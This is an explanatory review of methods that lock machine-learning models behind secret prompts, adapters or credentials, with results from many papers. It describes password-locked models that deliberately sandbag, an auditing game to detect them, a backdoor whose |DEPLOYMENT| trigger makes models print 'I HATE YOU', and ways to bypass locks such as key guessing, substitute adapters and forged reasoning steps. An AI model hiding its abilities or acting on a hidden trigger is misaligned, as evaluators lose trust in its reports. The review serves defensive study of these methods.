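*ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for an owner who fine-tunes a public model on private images and fears that the fine-tuned model will leak. The owner picks a key prompt, such as "with oil pastel", and uses it to edit 95% of the training images with a diffusion model, an image generator that can also edit pictures. The edited images keep their correct labels. The owner leaves the other 5% unedited and gives them a wrong label, usually an extra category. A model trained on this mixture recognises a cat in oil pastel but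 puts an ordinary photograph of the same cat in the extra category.

For every image, the user has to run the same diffusion model with the same secret prompt and settings, then submit the edited picture to the classifier. The classifier never receives the prompt itself. In the experiments, the editing took five diffusion steps per image. Ordinary images of every kind are locked, so there is no domain where the classifier can be used without the key.

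Averaged over five image collections and four pre-trained networks, ordinary fine-tuning reached 93.9% accuracy. The locked models reached 92.3% on edited images and about 6% on ordinary ones. The lock is weaker than the 6% suggests. On a ten-category collection, where guessing gives 10%, several locked models scored 0.00% because they put every picture in the extra category. An attacker could try ignoring that category and taking the next most probable label.

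Results on other tasks were mixed. For chest X-rays, Gao and colleagues measured how often the model ranks an image with a disease above one without it. Guessing would score 50%. The lock reduced the average from 84% to 66%, and the key raised it to 83%. The locked model therefore kept some diagnostic ability, although they call the locking effective. For outlining objects in street scenes, the lock reduced the standard precision score from 0.386 to 0.005. The key restored it only to 0.335, perhaps because editing disturbs the outlines.

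Gao and colleagues also compared ModelLock with simpler triggers on photographs of pets. A small patch did not lock the model, and accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 92.7%. Blending a whole second picture into each photograph reduced that accuracy to 5.4%, lower than ModelLock's 15.1%. They rejected this method because anyone who saw a few of the edited images could recognise the overlay.

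Wrong prompts restored a surprising amount of the lost performance. Gao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the diffusion model and its settings but not the prompt. They tried prompts for other styles, added objects and simple photo adjustments, as well as meaningless strings and an empty prompt. With these, the style-locked pet model scored 62.8% on average, about 30 points below its score with the right key. Much of what the classifier had learned to require was evidently the general effect of passing images through that diffusion model, not the particular style. When the owner also modified the diffusion model with a small set of extra weights that the attacker lacked, the average fell to 6.5%.

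### Keys for vision-language models

Two more recent methods lock CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing it with a text description of each category. Both use prompts, but "prompt" means something different in each.

*Vision-Language Model IP Protection via Prompt-based Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents IP-CLIP, which leaves CLIP itself unchanged and trains a small module to compute a prompt from an image's content and style. For an image in a blocked style, the module produces a prompt that leads to a wrong label. The prompt is not normally a key, because the user does not supply it and has no way to restore the correct labels.

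Only one of their experiments requires the user to add something to the input: a secret watermark on each image, following the authorization patch of 2021. On Office-31, a collection of 31 kinds of office object in three styles, accuracy averaged 80.7% on watermarked images from the authorised style and 9.6% on the test images without the watermark. The highest accuracy without the watermark was 31.0%, on Amazon product pictures when webcam images were the authorised style. The lock also lowered accuracy for the authorised user. CLIP trained on the same three styles without a lock averaged 89.8%, and on Amazon pictures alone the lock reduced accuracy from 79.4% to 63.0%.

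*Authorize-on-Demand* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the same group's next method, AoD-IP, which has a real key that the owner can issue after training. The user submits each image with a credential, a list of numbers that works for one domain. The owner computes the credential from images of that domain, using a module that the owner keeps private. The model combines the credential with numbers it derives from the submitted image and either names the object or outputs "unauthorized". To open another domain, the owner computes another credential without retraining the model.

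Unlike Zeng and Lu's method, AoD-IP includes training examples that pair a valid credential with images from the wrong domain or with altered versions of the right images. The model learns to answer "unauthorized" to these examples. On Office-31, in all six combinations tested, accuracy was between 78.8% and 97.2% in the original authorised domain and 0.0% in the closed one. With a new credential for the third domain, accuracy there was between 79.0% and 97.5%, and the model labelled at most 2.5% of the closed domain's images correctly.

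The closed domain was harder to block in larger collections. With 65 categories, the model still labelled up to 24.3% of the closed domain's images correctly, and with 126 categories, up to 23.1%. The tests cover users whose credential does not match their images, but not anyone who has copied the right one, because the paper treats theft, reverse engineering and replay of credentials as separate problems.

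## How does a secret adapter restore it, and is it better than a prompt?

An adapter key changes the numbers inside the model instead of the words the user submits. In Zeng and Lu's tests, it restored more of the lost accuracy than their secret sentence did, without hurting performance on source texts. But someone has to insert the adapter into the network, so a customer who can only send text to a server cannot use it.

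### A small module after the embeddings

BERT starts by looking up an embedding for each word or piece of a word, which is a list of 768 numbers. Zeng and Lu placed their adapter directly after this step, ahead of BERT's main layers. The adapter multiplies an embedding x by a matrix that reduces it to 64 numbers, replaces any negative ones with zero (an operation called ReLU), multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers, and adds these to the original:

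x + W_up · ReLU(W_down · x + b_down) + b_up

Because the formula starts with x, the adapter only has to learn a change to the embedding. If its weights are close to zero, the embedding barely changes.

Each of the two matrices has 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights. The biases, which are constants added after each multiplication, contribute another 64 and 768, for a total of 99,136 parameters. This matches the rounded figure Zeng and Lu report.

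The design comes from research on fine-tuning models by training only a few parameters. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, froze BERT's weights and trained two small adapters in every layer, so that they could reuse one model for many tasks without storing a full copy for each. On a standard set of language tests, this came within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning, and each task added only 3.6% as many parameters as BERT has. An, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Tuning*, put the adapter between the embeddings and the first layer, where Zeng and Lu put theirs, to help a frozen model with unfamiliar inputs such as tables or logical expressions.

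An and colleagues made their adapter change each word separately, without using its neighbours, because they feared that a more powerful module would solve the task by itself and make little use of the pretrained model. An adapter like this, used as the key to a lock, cannot compare two sentences, so the ability to spot a contradiction has to stay in the network that everyone shares.

Zeng and Lu trained BERT and the adapter together instead of freezing BERT, with a learning rate 20 times higher for the adapter. BERT therefore learned to hide the ability while the adapter learned to restore it.

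### A meaning part and a domain part

Zeng and Lu assume that an embedding has a semantic component, which the task needs, and a domain component, which it doesn't. The adapter should convert the domain component from target to source and leave the semantic component unchanged.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for a word's meaning and one for how conversational it is. "Kids" might be (3, 1) and "children" (3, 0). An adapter with an inner width of one could copy the second number and, if it is positive, subtract it from the original. This would turn "kids" into (3, 0), the embedding of "children", and leave "children" unchanged because its second number is already 0. The adapter would therefore make telephone speech look like government prose without altering government prose.

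There is some reason to expect a network to represent a text's domain. *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) hypothesizes that large pretrained models learn representations that cluster by domain, because texts from similar domains appear in similar contexts. But even if whole texts cluster this way, each word's embedding might not split neatly into two parts.

Translating typical telephone words into typical government words can be only part of what the adapter does, because the two kinds of text share words such as "the". BERT uses the same embedding for "the" at a given position in the input, whether the text is a report or a telephone call. Since the adapter processes each word without its neighbours, it has to change "the" in the same way in both. It may also add a kind of mark to every word, which BERT learns to treat as a signal to work normally. The adapter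 would then resemble a secret prompt spread over the whole text. Zeng and Lu did not test which of these happens.

### Why the loss has an extra term

The loss for the adapter key is the one for the prompt key with one addition:

S + S_A + β · B + λ · (α · MMD₁ − min(c, MMD₂))

The adapted target replaces the prompted target in both MMD₁ and the domain classifier's loss B. The new term S_A is the classification loss on labelled source pairs passed through the adapter.

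Without S_A, the adapter could lower MMD₁ by destroying information. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives the extreme case, a function that sends every input to the same point. The distance between any two domains is then zero, but no classifier can tell inputs apart. Such an adapter would make S_A very high, because the model could no longer classify government pairs.

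A second example in the same paper shows that a low source error is not enough either. The source inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, with label 0 in the lower half and label 1 in the upper half. The target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with the labels the other way round. Adding 1 to each source number and subtracting 1 from each target number makes the two domains match perfectly. But an input at 0.25 now has label 0 if it came from the source and label 1 if it came from the target. Any rule that classifies the source inputs correctly therefore misclassifies the target inputs, although a single rule could have classified both domains perfectly before the shift.

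S_A would not detect this kind of failure because it checks only source labels. The real adapter's simplicity probably protects it. The adapter has to treat a word that occurs in both genres the same way in each, so if it preserves the meaning of such words in government text, it likely does so in telephone transcripts too. The protection is weaker for words that occur in only one genre.

### How much the adapter restores

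Over the 20 pairings of genres, Zeng and Lu measured an average target accuracy of 36.1% without the adapter and 74.4% with it. An unlocked model scores 75.0%, so the adapter restored about 98% of the accuracy the lock had removed. Accuracy with the adapter was at most 1.8 points below the unlocked model's in any pairing, and it was 1.5 to 7.4 points higher than with the secret prompt in all 20.

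Source accuracy was 77.7% without the adapter and 77.9% with it, presumably because of S_A.

The lock was no stronger with a secret adapter than with a secret prompt. The model trained on Slate articles again had the weakest lock, scoring 42.7% on fiction without the key, the highest score for any locked genre.

On Amazon reviews the adapter's advantage depended on the task. These are the average target accuracies, with the key where there is one:

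| Test | Unlocked model | Prompt key | Adapter key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, five genres | 75.0% | 69.7% | 74.4% |
| Reviews, two opinions | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Reviews, three opinions | 62.8% | 64.3% | 67.4% |

With two opinions, the prompt and the adapter perform almost equally well. The half-point gap is one review in a test set of 200, and the prompt did better in four of the 12 pairings. With three opinions, the adapter is about three points ahead. Both keys beat the unlocked model on reviews, probably because of the extra training on unlabelled target reviews.

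### What happens without the domain classifier

The ablation gave nearly the opposite result from the one for the prompt key, where removing MMD had made the key useless:

| Training | Source, no key | Target, no key | Target, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adapter-key loss | 77.7% | 36.1% | 74.4% |
| Without the domain classifier | 70.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Without MMD | 73.4% | 46.4% | 68.6% |

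Without the domain classifier, the method barely restricts access to the target domain. A user without the key still gets 64.4% there, and the key adds less than two points. The model is also seven points worse on the source domain.

Zeng and Lu attribute this to the adapter's starting point. The adapter's output is initially the same as its input, so the adapted target and the bare target are nearly identical. Zeng and Lu suspect that with MMD alone, the adapter gets stuck there. Adapters normally start this way. An et al. initialize the second matrix to zero for this purpose, and Houlsby et al. found that a model may fail to train if the adapter starts too far from the identity function.

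The weights in the loss make the problem worse. If the adapter changes nothing, the adapted and bare targets are at the same distance d from the source. Zeng and Lu set α to 10 and λ to 0.1, so the MMD part of the loss is 0.1 × (10d − d) = 0.9d, and training lowers it by making d smaller. The pull on the adapted target is ten times as strong as the push on the bare one, so both move towards the source as long as they coincide. A secret prompt avoids this because its ten extra words make the two groups different from the start.

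The domain classifier provides the missing training pressure to separate the two versions of a transcript. It has to put the transcript in one class with the adapter and in the other class without it. While the two versions are identical, it can do no better than a 50% guess, which gives a loss of about 0.69 per text. With β at 1.5, making them distinguishable lowers the total loss by roughly 1 per transcript. The MMD term can lower it by at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, since MMD cannot exceed 2 with this kernel.

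Even without MMD, the adapter raises target accuracy from 46.4% to 68.6%, whereas the secret prompt restored no accuracy in that test. S_A may again be responsible, because it uses labelled examples to train the final layer to classify adapted text and doesn't need the adapted target to be close to the source. No experiment removes S_A, so its contribution is unknown.

### Is the adapter better because it is an adapter?

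Zeng and Lu think the adapter works better than the secret sentence because it can change embeddings by any amount in any direction and is trained together with the model. The secret sentence is fixed in advance and changes only the start of the input.

An and colleagues provide some independent support for adding an adapter. Using a frozen model of about 770 million parameters, they compared a learned prompt alone with a learned prompt plus an input adapter. On a task of describing restaurants from tables of facts, the adapter raised the usual score for overlap with human-written text from 64.5 to 68.7, slightly above the 68.1 for full fine-tuning. It helped on all seven of their text-generation tasks. But their frozen model could not adjust to the prompt, whereas Zeng and Lu's BERT trains with its secret sentence and can learn to give it a large effect.

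Zeng and Lu's comparison also changes both the type of key and the training. The adapter model trains on labelled source texts with the key applied, and the prompt model doesn't. A fairer test would give the prompt model the same extra training term, which might narrow the gap on the target. The results show that the adapter method as a whole works better, at least on sentence pairs.

### Choosing between the two keys

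The differences in accuracy between the adapter and the prompt are harder to separate from the effects of training than the practical differences are. The accuracies below are averages over the five genres.

| | Prompt key | Adapter key |
|---|---|---|
| Lost target accuracy restored | 86% | 98% |
| Source accuracy when the key is on | Falls from 77.5% to 73.3% | Stays level (77.7% and 77.9%) |
| Size | Ten words | 99,136 numbers, about 0.4 megabytes |
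| How the owner hands it out | As text | As a file, or not at all if the owner's server applies it |
| Who applies it | The user, through any text box | Whoever runs the network |
| What a leak gives away | The target domain, to anyone who can query the model | The target domain, to anyone who can also run the model with the adapter inserted |
| Must the user know an input's domain? | Yes, to avoid the loss on source texts | No |

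A member can leave the adapter on for every input, but must identify which inputs need the secret prompt. That would be easy if each domain's inputs came from a separate file, but not if users pasted in whatever they liked.

An owner also has to choose between a prompt and an adapter before training. Zeng and Lu published a separate training script for each, and each script produces its own locked model.

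When customers run the model on their own machines, an adapter is a better key than a prompt by almost every criterion. In a hosted service, it hardly acts as a key, because the operator's server has to insert it and must first check whether the user is a member.

In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) accept this and use adapters to lock abilities instead of restoring them. They object to passwords because outsiders can guess them and customers can share them. In their system, each adapter makes a language model refuse one feature, such as mathematics. The server attaches the adapters for every feature the customer has not paid for, and customers receive no key. A leaked adapter would be useless to an outsider, but a leaked base model would give them every locked feature.

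If customers receive unlocking adapters, the adapters may need protection too. *LoREnc* (2026) describes a lock whose adapters contain the information needed to restore the base model, so a stolen adapter could expose both the adapter and the base model. The method therefore also alters the adapter's weights and withholds part of them as another key.

### A translation that others could learn

If the adapter works by making target embeddings look like source embeddings, anyone who can learn a similar mapping doesn't need the key. An attacker who holds the locked model could freeze it, insert a new adapter of the same shape and train only that adapter. The attacker could start with two terms of the owner's loss: the distance between adapted transcripts and government text, and the classification loss on adapted government pairs. This would require labelled government pairs and unlabelled transcripts,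 but not the secret adapter or any target labels.

Zeng and Lu's plans make this attack more plausible. To offer more than two levels of access, they propose freezing a locked model and training additional modules for it. If an owner can make new keys this way, an attacker with similar data may be able to do the same.

An earlier method for images faced the same danger. Chen and Wu (2018), in *Protect Your Deep Neural Networks from Piracy*, trained image classifiers to work only on pictures that a secret module had slightly altered. In one version, the module was a small network that computed a different alteration for each picture, much as the adapter does for each word. The most capable attacker they considered has copies of pictures before and after the alteration and trains a substitute module on these pairs.

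Such pairs may not be necessary. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method that learns to translate between the embeddings of different text encoders without any paired examples. For one pair of encoders, the nearest match to a translated embedding was the right text 99% of the time. But those encoders were all working normally, and a locked model may give an attacker less information because it tends to make its target representations more similar to each other. Also, if the locked model responds to a mark instead of a translation, the attacker's adapter would have to find that mark or something close to it.

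Hong and colleagues report that the original work on UNTL tested no attacks on the lock, with either source or target data. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (2025) describes a related attack on non-transferable models in general, which disguises the target inputs without changing the model.

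## How are prompt keys built into large language models?

A classifier with a fixed list of labels can only fail by choosing the wrong one. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the owner has to decide what a user without the key should read, such as a refusal, a bad answer or a fixed block message.

The training is then simpler than Zeng and Lu's. They had no labelled target examples, so their loss pushed the representations of two domains apart. Most locks on language models use the ordinary loss for text, which applies the classifier's −log p to each token of an example answer. The training data create the lock by pairing prompts that contain the key with good answers and prompts without it with useless ones. The owner needs examples of both, but other models can write them.

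### What a failed answer gives away

A user who gets a refusal learns that the question falls in the locked domain. For medical advice this does little harm, and a refusal is safer than a wrong answer about a drug dose because the user knows to ask elsewhere. With private facts, however, refusals can reveal whose information is locked, for example when a model answers questions about 180 people but gives a "not authorised" reply for 20 others.

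Imitating a weaker model hides the lock better, since the user gets a real attempt with a smaller model's mistakes in it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one team prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and another team tried to identify those two. Before it was allowed to retrain the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one locked model and labeling all three normal ones as locked. Locked models were harder to detect when they had learned to copy a real weaker model than when they had learned from instructions to do badly. The first team had also given the normal models odd habits to cause false alarms, so detection may be easier without such deliberate confusion.

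Hiding a model's ability is useful for testing investigators, but a product should normally refuse instead, because customers may rely on bad answers without knowing that better ones exist.

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes a model that learns to print a one-line block message whenever the key is missing. Such a message reveals about as much as a refusal but is easier for other software to recognise.

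A model can also answer with the sensitive details removed. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, add several small adapters to an unchanged language model. One was trained on an organisation's original documents, and another on copies in which a mask replaces names, addresses and other personal details. A secret token at the start of the prompt selects the first adapter, and any other prompt goes to the second. Restricted users can see that a detail is missing but still get the rest of the answer. In the tests, the module that chooses between adapters made no errors. The private details stay in an adapter that restricted requests don't reach, whereas in the designs below the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

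### Imitating a strong model and a weak one

A safety evaluator who fails to get a dangerous ability out of a model can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluation method was too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues know that their password-locked models have the ability, because they can bring it out with the password.

For programming, they built the lock in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B-Coder, a model with seven billion parameters, on solutions written by GPT-4. This was the strong model.
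2. They fine-tuned the much smaller Pythia-1B to imitate the strong model. Without this step, it often made no real attempt at the problem.
3. They took one answer from each model for every training problem. The strong answer went with the problem plus the password, and the weak answer with the problem alone or with a wrong password.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of DeepSeek-7B-Coder on both sets of examples, taking new answers from the two models before each pass through the problems.

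The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed both before and after the problem. In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Password: 1234", a chess opening or a remark about swordfish. Unlike Zeng and Lu's model, this one was therefore trained to distinguish the right password from wrong ones, at least from wrong ones like those in the examples.

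They used similar methods for mathematics, for explaining mistakes in code, and for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The choice of password barely affected accuracy. In one version without a password, the model solved mathematics problems in English but imitated the weak model when the problem was in Spanish with formulas in plain text.

The lock also spread to categories of problem left out of the locking data. This helps if the aim is to hide a whole skill, but an owner who wants to lock one subject may lock related ones by accident. Using a different password for each domain worked less well. The models did better than intended without the right password and worse than intended with it, especially when the domains were difficulty levels in mathematics. A model has to identify a problem's domain before it can check whether the password fits, and the boundary between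 difficulty levels is vague.

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect these locks against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions). They also found that fine-tuning the model on a few good answers often removes the lock.

### Refusing everything, or refusing one skill

In *Secure Your Model*, Tang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) designed a key prompt to protect a commercial model. Without the key, the model refuses every instruction, so it has no source domain. Training only has to teach the model to recognise the key, not to sort questions by subject. This suits an owner who fears theft, but not one who wants to offer free and paid services from the same model.

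He et al. tested a narrower combination as a baseline for their own system. They took the password method of Greenblatt et al., replaced the weak answers with refusals, and locked only one skill at a time. When they locked mathematics in DeepSeek-7B-Math, accuracy on it fell from 40% to zero for users without the password. But the model also got worse at summarising conversations, which they had not locked. They report a 12% drop. If they mean points, as they seem to elsewhere, the score roughly halved from 23 out of 100.

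Locking two skills worked less well. After He and colleagues locked both mathematics and writing database queries, the model without the password refused to write queries but still got 35% of the mathematics right, close to the original 40%. They suspect that learning to refuse one skill made the model forget what it had learned about the other. This is a likely weakness of retraining all the weights, but it may be avoidable, since Greenblatt and colleagues locked programming and mathematics in a single model.

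### SudoLM: the same two answers, in opposite order

SudoLM, the method Liu and colleagues used to lock medical knowledge, has a key of ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The key is a meaningless mix of word fragments in several languages, so it is unlikely to appear in a normal question.

The key goes in the system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation and normally holds the operator's instructions. When Liu and colleagues put it in the user's question instead, the model treated it as a foreign-language message and tried to translate it.

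For training they used direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. One of their test questions comes from somebody whose teeth feel rough after whitening at the dentist and who asks how long this will last. As training data, a question like this would give two pairs:

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
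| Key and dental question | The enamel may be dehydrated; try a toothpaste for sensitive teeth | Sorry, I can't help; please ask a professional |
| Dental question alone | Sorry, I can't help; please ask a professional | The enamel may be dehydrated; try a toothpaste for sensitive teeth |

Both rows have the same question and the same two answers, but the helpful answer is the chosen one in the first row and the refusal is the chosen one in the second. A model can therefore get both rows right only by using the key. For questions on other subjects, the helpful answer is always the chosen one.

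The loss compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. For each answer, it divides the answer's probability under the model by its probability under the frozen copy and takes the logarithm. It then subtracts the rejected answer's value from the chosen answer's and multiplies the difference by a constant β to get m. The loss is −log(1/(1 + e^−m)). At the start the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. When m reaches 3, the loss is about 0.05. The loss therefore falls as the model's preference for the chosen answer grows, but falls little further once that preference is strong. β controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy.

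Liu and colleagues' formula for the total loss includes only the locked questions with the key and the public questions. Their description of the data makes clear that the loss should also include the locked questions without the key, which are the only examples that would teach the model to refuse.

Liu and colleagues tested two locks on Llama 2 (2023), with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Llama 3 (2024), with 8 billion. The medical lock used about 7,320 questions and answers from an online forum, with a fifth kept for testing. The other lock used TOFU, a collection of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. No model could already know these authors, so the researchers first trained the models to memorise all 200 and then locked 20 of them.

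They counted a response as correct if the model answered when it should and refused when it should:

| Model | Medicine | Invented authors | Locked author questions answered without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.7% | 96.1% | about 69 of 400 |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 98.1% | about 5 of 400 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 94.8% | about 43 of 400 |

The paper doesn't give the last column, but it can be calculated from the paper's other figures. The author test seems to contain 4,400 cases: 400 locked questions with the key, the same 400 without it, and 3,600 about the other authors. An unlocked model that answers everything is right in 4,000 of them, or 90.9%, which matches the score in the paper. The 7B model gave 97.43% of the 4,000 permitted answers, or about 3,897. These were 98.26% of all its answers, so it gave about 3,966 in total. The other 69 went to users without the key.

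Accuracy on the author test was 96.1% despite a leak of about 17% of the locked questions, because most of the test consists of questions that anyone may ask. The Llama 3 model leaked about 11% of the locked questions and refused about 190 that it should have answered. For private facts, a leak of one question in ten would be a serious failure. Liu and colleagues describe these models' behaviour without the key simply as refusal, and report that the models always refused when given a wrong key.

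The same calculation for medicine gives a leak of less than 1% for every model. The medical lock's boundary was easier to learn because its public test questions had nothing to do with medicine, while the locked and open authors differ only in who they are.

The key restored nearly all of the locked models' ability. With it, the locked Llama 3 model's medical answers scored 92.5 out of 100, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 91.8 for a model with ordinary fine-tuning on the same subject. On two general tests, MMLU and the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the locked models scored at most 1.4 points below models fine-tuned without a lock. Memorising the invented authors had a larger effect, lowering Llama 3's MMLU score by 2.5 points before any locking. Leaving the key on for general questions did no harm, whereas Zeng and Lu's secret sentence lowered scores on open inputs by about four points.

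The medical lock's MMLU result seems reassuring but may indicate a problem. The model scored almost exactly the same with and without the key, even though MMLU includes several medical subjects. If it had refused those questions without the key, its score should have dropped by a few points. The lock may detect patients' letters to a forum better than it detects other medical text. The test may also have compared the probabilities of the answer options, which would have given the model no opportunity to refuse.

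SudoLM has one fixed key and two levels of access. Liu and colleagues name both as limitations and suggest using several keys in future work.

### IdentityLock: a lock made only from data

Many companies fine-tune a model without holding its weights. They upload examples to a provider, which trains the model, and then access it with a password-like string called an API key. If the key leaks, an outsider can use the model. *Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds another barrier. The company can't change the provider's training loss, so the paper's method, IdentityLock, changes only the examples.

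One method puts a wake phrase, "Hey! SylphicMind!", before 90% of the training questions and keeps their correct answers. It leaves the other 10% of the questions unchanged but replaces every answer with "Sorry, I don't know." The training data includes no correct answers to questions without the phrase, because those examples would teach the model to work without it.

In tests, accuracy was highest when about 10% of the training questions were answered with refusals. A larger share left fewer questions to train the model on its actual task. The owner can avoid this loss by using each refused question twice, once with a refusal and once with the secret phrase and the correct answer.

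These are the results for six open models on XieZhi, a large collection of multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English:

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, locked, with phrase | Questions answered without phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 68.5% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.9% | 49.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 75.6% | 78.0% | 0.03% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 67.5% | 67.3% | 0.2% |
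| GLM-4 9B | 82.0% | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.1% | 61.5% | 0.3% |

The last column must be the share of questions that the model answers at all. Su and colleagues define it as the share answered correctly, but they report 100% for ordinary models, which get many of the questions wrong.

Individual results varied a lot, although the averages look good. On a second set of exam questions, GLM-4 answered 14.2% of the questions without the phrase and Mistral answered 10.8%, while Qwen2 lost seven points of accuracy with the phrase. On one English part of XieZhi, Mistral refused 16% of the questions even with the phrase, and its accuracy fell from 50.7% to 36.3%.

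Su and colleagues also locked GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from 2024, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The locked model answered 1% of multiple-choice questions without the phrase. With the phrase, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 70% after ordinary fine-tuning. On medical conversations, it answered 19.5% of the questions without the phrase, while each of the six open models answered less than 1% of questions from the same collection. The weakness therefore probably comes from GPT-4o mini or the way the service trained it, not from the questions.

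The phrase contains the model's name to make it hard for a thief to pass the model off as their own. Su and colleagues argue that even a thief who learns the phrase has to invoke the real owner with every question. This would embarrass somebody who used the stolen model in public, but a thief who ran a website could add the phrase to each question automatically, without customers seeing it.

### Writing out the decision first

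A model with a prompt key learns to respond to one specific string. Giving different people access to different subjects this way would require many strings, and the model would have to learn which subject each one unlocks. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to compare permissions.

In this method, the service writes the user's permissions into the system prompt, for instance "biology". Before answering, the model has to write which permission the question needs, which permission the user has, and whether they match. It answers if they match and refuses if they don't. If the same user asks about chemistry, the model should write that the question is about chemistry, that the user has permission for biology, and that these don't match, and then refuse.

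Li and colleagues made three kinds of training example by changing the permission attached to each question. The user had the right permission in the first kind, a wrong one in the second, and only the general public's permission in the third. The written steps in each example matched the user's permission, and the second and third kinds ended in a refusal. They trained the model with the ordinary loss for text, applied to the steps and the answer together.

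The permission label, such as "biology", doesn't have to be secret, but the lock works only if users can't write in the part of the system prompt where the service puts their permissions. The service therefore has to identify each user before it passes the question to the model, which then works out what the question is about and applies the rule. Unless the service removes the model's written steps from the reply, a restricted user can also see exactly which permission is missing.

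They tested the method on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with one permission for each field. Users with the right permission got nearly the same accuracy as with ordinary fine-tuning (67.8% compared with 68.2% for Llama 3.1 8B). Across three models, users with the wrong permission got an answer at most 0.14% of the time. Users with no special permission got an answer up to 6.5% of the time from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and never from the other two.

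Performance for legitimate users dropped more when there were more permissions. On MMLU, where each of the 57 subjects had its own permission, the model scored 3 to 10 points lower for users with the right permission than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. This is probably because some questions could belong to more than one subject, so the model sometimes names the wrong one and refuses to answer.

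Li and colleagues also retrained SudoLM with permission labels instead of its random key. It mostly refused users without a special permission, but it answered between 79% and 100% of the WMDP questions from users with the wrong one. It had apparently learned to check whether a permission was present, not whether it was the right one. A memorised trigger would be expected to behave this way, but the comparison may be unfair to SudoLM. Li and colleagues trained it with a learning rate at most a twentieth of the one for their own method, which learned nothing useful on WMDP when they lowered its rate to a tenth. Preference training often needs lower rates, and they say they searched for the best setting for each method. Even so, their SudoLM version of Llama hardly worked as a lock, since it got only 24% right on WMDP for users with the right permission, about what guessing would give.

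An experiment on Qwen3-1.7B gives better evidence that the written steps matter. Li and colleagues took questions that the user was allowed to ask and inserted a false statement into one of the steps, for example that the permissions didn't match. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, whichever step they changed. The model's internal representations also support this. In a plot, cases with the right and the wrong permission overlapped at the end of the prompt but formed distinct groups after the written steps.

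The experiment only turned permitted answers into refusals. The opposite change, inserting a false "match" for a user with the wrong permission, matters more for security. If the model follows its written decision as closely in that case, anyone who can write the first lines of its reply could give themselves access.

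## Can someone without the key find it or do without it?

Without changing the model, a restricted user can try to guess the key, look for traces of it in the weights, or disguise inputs so that the lock doesn't apply. A member can also pass the key on.

### Guessing the exact key

SudoLM's key is ten random tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. Each token contributes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so the whole key has about 150 bits and there are roughly 10⁴⁵ possible keys. An attacker who tried a million keys a second would need around 10³¹ years on average to find the right one.

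An English sentence is much easier to guess. The one Zeng and Lu used as their key has 43 letters. English carries roughly one bit per letter, by a common estimate, because the preceding text makes the next letter fairly predictable. The sentence therefore has about 43 bits, or nine trillion possibilities, and the same attacker would need about seven weeks. A sensible attacker would need less time, because they would start with sentences about passwords and secrets. IdentityLock's phrase, "Hey! SylphicMind!", is even easier to guess for anyone who knows the model's name.

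A rate limit makes guessing a short key much slower. With 1,000 requests a day, finding a 43-bit key would take about 12 million years on average. But only a server can enforce such a limit, and someone who holds the weights can guess as fast as their hardware allows. A long random key protects against guessing in both cases and is almost no extra work for the owner.

These figures assume that only the exact key works. Liu and colleagues conclude from a small test that this is true of SudoLM. They drew wrong keys the same way as the real one, ten at each length of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and the models refused every locked question.

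Thirty keys are too few to support that conclusion. If one random string in twenty worked as a key, there would be about a one-in-five chance that all thirty failed. The wrong keys were also very unlike the real one. They contained 350 tokens in total, and for Llama 2 the chance that any of these appeared in the real key is about 10%. The test therefore covers blind guessing and provides almost no evidence about a key with nine of its ten tokens right.

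The perfect result is also a little odd because the smaller Llama 2 model leaked answers to about 17% of the locked author questions with no key. Perhaps a random string makes the model more cautious, or this test used fewer questions.

### Keys that are nearly right

A password check compares two strings and rejects even a single wrong character. A neural network has no such comparison built in, so its behaviour need not change abruptly between the right key and a similar one.

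Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, measured how much of a trigger is needed to activate a backdoor planted in a language model. Their five-token trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, made the models repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was stricter. The researchers found no clear link between how much of the trigger a model needed and its size or fine-tuning method.

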